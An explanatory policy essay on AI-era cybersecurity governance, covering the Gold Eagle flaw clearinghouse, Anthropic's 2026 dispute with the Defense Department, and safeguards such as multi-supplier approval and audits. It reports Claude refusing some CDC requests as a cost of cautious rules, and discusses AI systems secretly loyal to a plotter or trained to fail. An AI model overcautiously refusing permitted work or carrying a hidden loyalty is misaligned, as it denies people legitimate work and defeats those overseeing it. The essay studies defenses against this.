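| Limit on OpenAI's latest model | The White House | Asked the company to restrict its release |
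| Gold Eagle | President Trump | Created a clearinghouse that companies may join |

Glasswing gave several independent organizations a chance to repair their systems before similar abilities spread. But a private company decided who should be protected first, and no public body had agreed on the criteria. Government control would make that choice more accountable to voters, but could also give the best hacking tools to the officials most able to misuse them. The executive order that created Gold Eagle calls for a system in which companies would give the federal government advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Agencies could use that time to protect their own networks or to break into others, and few outsiders would have a comparable model to help them detect a break-in.

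### Central lists of unrepaired flaws

Someone who discovers a software flaw can report it to the manufacturer for repair or use it to break into machines that have it. A central list of unrepaired flaws therefore helps defenders decide what to fix first, but anyone who can read the list can also use it to plan attacks.

Gold Eagle, launched on July 14, 2026, is meant to keep government and industry from duplicating work on the same flaws. According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle assesses the report, and the flaw and a suggested repair later appear on the website. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that companies don't have to report flaws or obtain a license. The program coordinates repairs but mostly leaves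 companies to make them.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The officials named in the executive order include the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both defends American systems and hacks foreign ones. An agency with both jobs may be tempted to delay a repair so that it can keep using the flaw.

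The danger from a clearinghouse depends on how many flaws companies report and how quickly they repair them. If it receives 50 reports a week and each flaw takes eight weeks to repair, it holds about 400 unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI raises the number of reports to 500 a week, it holds 4,000 at the same repair time. Cutting the repair time to two weeks would reduce that to 1,000. Funding repairs therefore does more for security than collecting reports faster than anyone can act on them.

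China requires manufacturers to report flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, while the European Union requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Under Chinese rules in force since 2021, a manufacturer must tell the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a first warning within 24 hours. If a manufacturer found 100 flaws in a year and attackers exploited three of them, the Chinese ministry would learn of all 100 and the European authorities of only those three. The European list would be less useful for spying and less valuable to a thief, but the Chinese government would have more warning of flaws that attackers had yet to find.

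Secret attack tools can leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue did. The agency had built it to exploit a flaw in Windows and had kept the flaw secret for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals among others. Many victims had not installed the two-month-old patch, so telling Microsoft about the flaw earlier would have helped only if customers had also installed the patch sooner.

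A designer can limit the store of unrepaired flaws by giving manufacturers the full report on each flaw immediately and requiring independent approval for any delay. Different teams could keep the records for different products, so that no single account gives access to all of them. Forethought also recommends that several parties monitor defensive hacking, to catch anyone who exploits a flaw instead of helping to repair it. The drawback is that more people learn about each flaw.

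### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the US government from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

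On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He also said the department had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

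Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said the designation did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

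In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

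The two courts emphasized different kinds of restriction. The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy was only a contract, that the company could not enforce it technically, and that it could not directly see how the department used Claude. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and found it reasonable to fear that the company might use such training to block work the department considered authorized. Both descriptions can be true, because a company with no access to a model after delivery can still shape the next version before delivering it.

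The dispute suggests that one supplier can do little to restrain a determined government. Forethought had hoped that contracts would be hard to evade, since a government cannot rewrite the terms by itself. The department instead canceled Anthropic's contracts, began removing Claude and could turn to other suppliers. The courts did not act quickly either. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interference with the military during a conflict. Anthropic's refusal did make the disagreement public.

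Whether a supplier should have this power is a harder question. Hegseth had a fair point that an elected government, not a company, should make military decisions, and Anthropic's chief executive agreed with the general principle. But a company can refuse to sell a product for a particular use without taking over those decisions, especially if it states its limits openly and offers to help the customer switch, as Anthropic did. Secretly training a model to fail would be much worse, because the public could not tell a principled restriction from a hidden loyalty. Punishing a company for stating its limits openly gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about theirs. A law setting the same surveillance limits for every supplier would settle the matter better than separate contracts, because the government could not avoid those limits by changing suppliers.

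### Safeguards and their costs

A center could buy AI from three companies and carry out a drastic command only if at least two of the three systems approve. If each system has an independent 1 percent chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotter, the chance that at least two are is about 0.03 percent. The center has to pay for three systems and may have to accept one that is weaker than the best. The protection also disappears if all three companies built their products on one developer's model. Using several suppliers protects the state from any one of them, but it also makes it easier for the state to replace a supplier that objects.

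Developers can train a model to follow published rules, such as obeying the law, refusing to serve a political party and refusing to help anyone build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Outsiders can look for gaps, but someone still has to interpret the rules. If the model follows what the rules' writers intended, the writers gain too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use the model to seize power, and if it relies on the text alone, a plotter may find a loophole. Testing the model on thousands of difficult cases would reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Cautious rules can also obstruct legitimate work, as when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

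**Audits for hidden loyalties.** Auditors need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the code and the record of who changed it. Giving them this access exposes trade secrets and gives more people a chance to steal the model. Taking a digital fingerprint of the finished model and storing copies in several places is much easier, but it reveals only later tampering, not a loyalty added during training. A government that fears sabotage by its supplier could demand both checks, which would give it better evidence than its opinion of the company's motives.

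**Legislative oversight.** Forethought wants legislators from all major parties to be told what the most powerful models can do and who is using them. The legislators would need expert staff with security clearances, and each additional person could leak a secret. Oversight also fails if the president's party controls the committee and won't ask questions, though giving the minority party its own right to see the records would help. It can fail, too, if an oversight body loses its members, as the American privacy board did.

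**Shared access.** Each additional organization that holds a powerful hacking model could leak it, but if only one held it, nobody else could check how that organization used it. Giving outsiders monitored access through the developer's computers, instead of a copy of the model, would reduce the risk of theft. The developer could still cut them off, so their right to access should not depend on the developer's consent.

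The people who approve drastic commands, such as disconnecting a newspaper or a political party, should work for different institutions, so that one leader cannot dismiss everyone who might refuse. Filling one such post around the clock takes about five people, so three posts would take about 15, a small expense for a national center.
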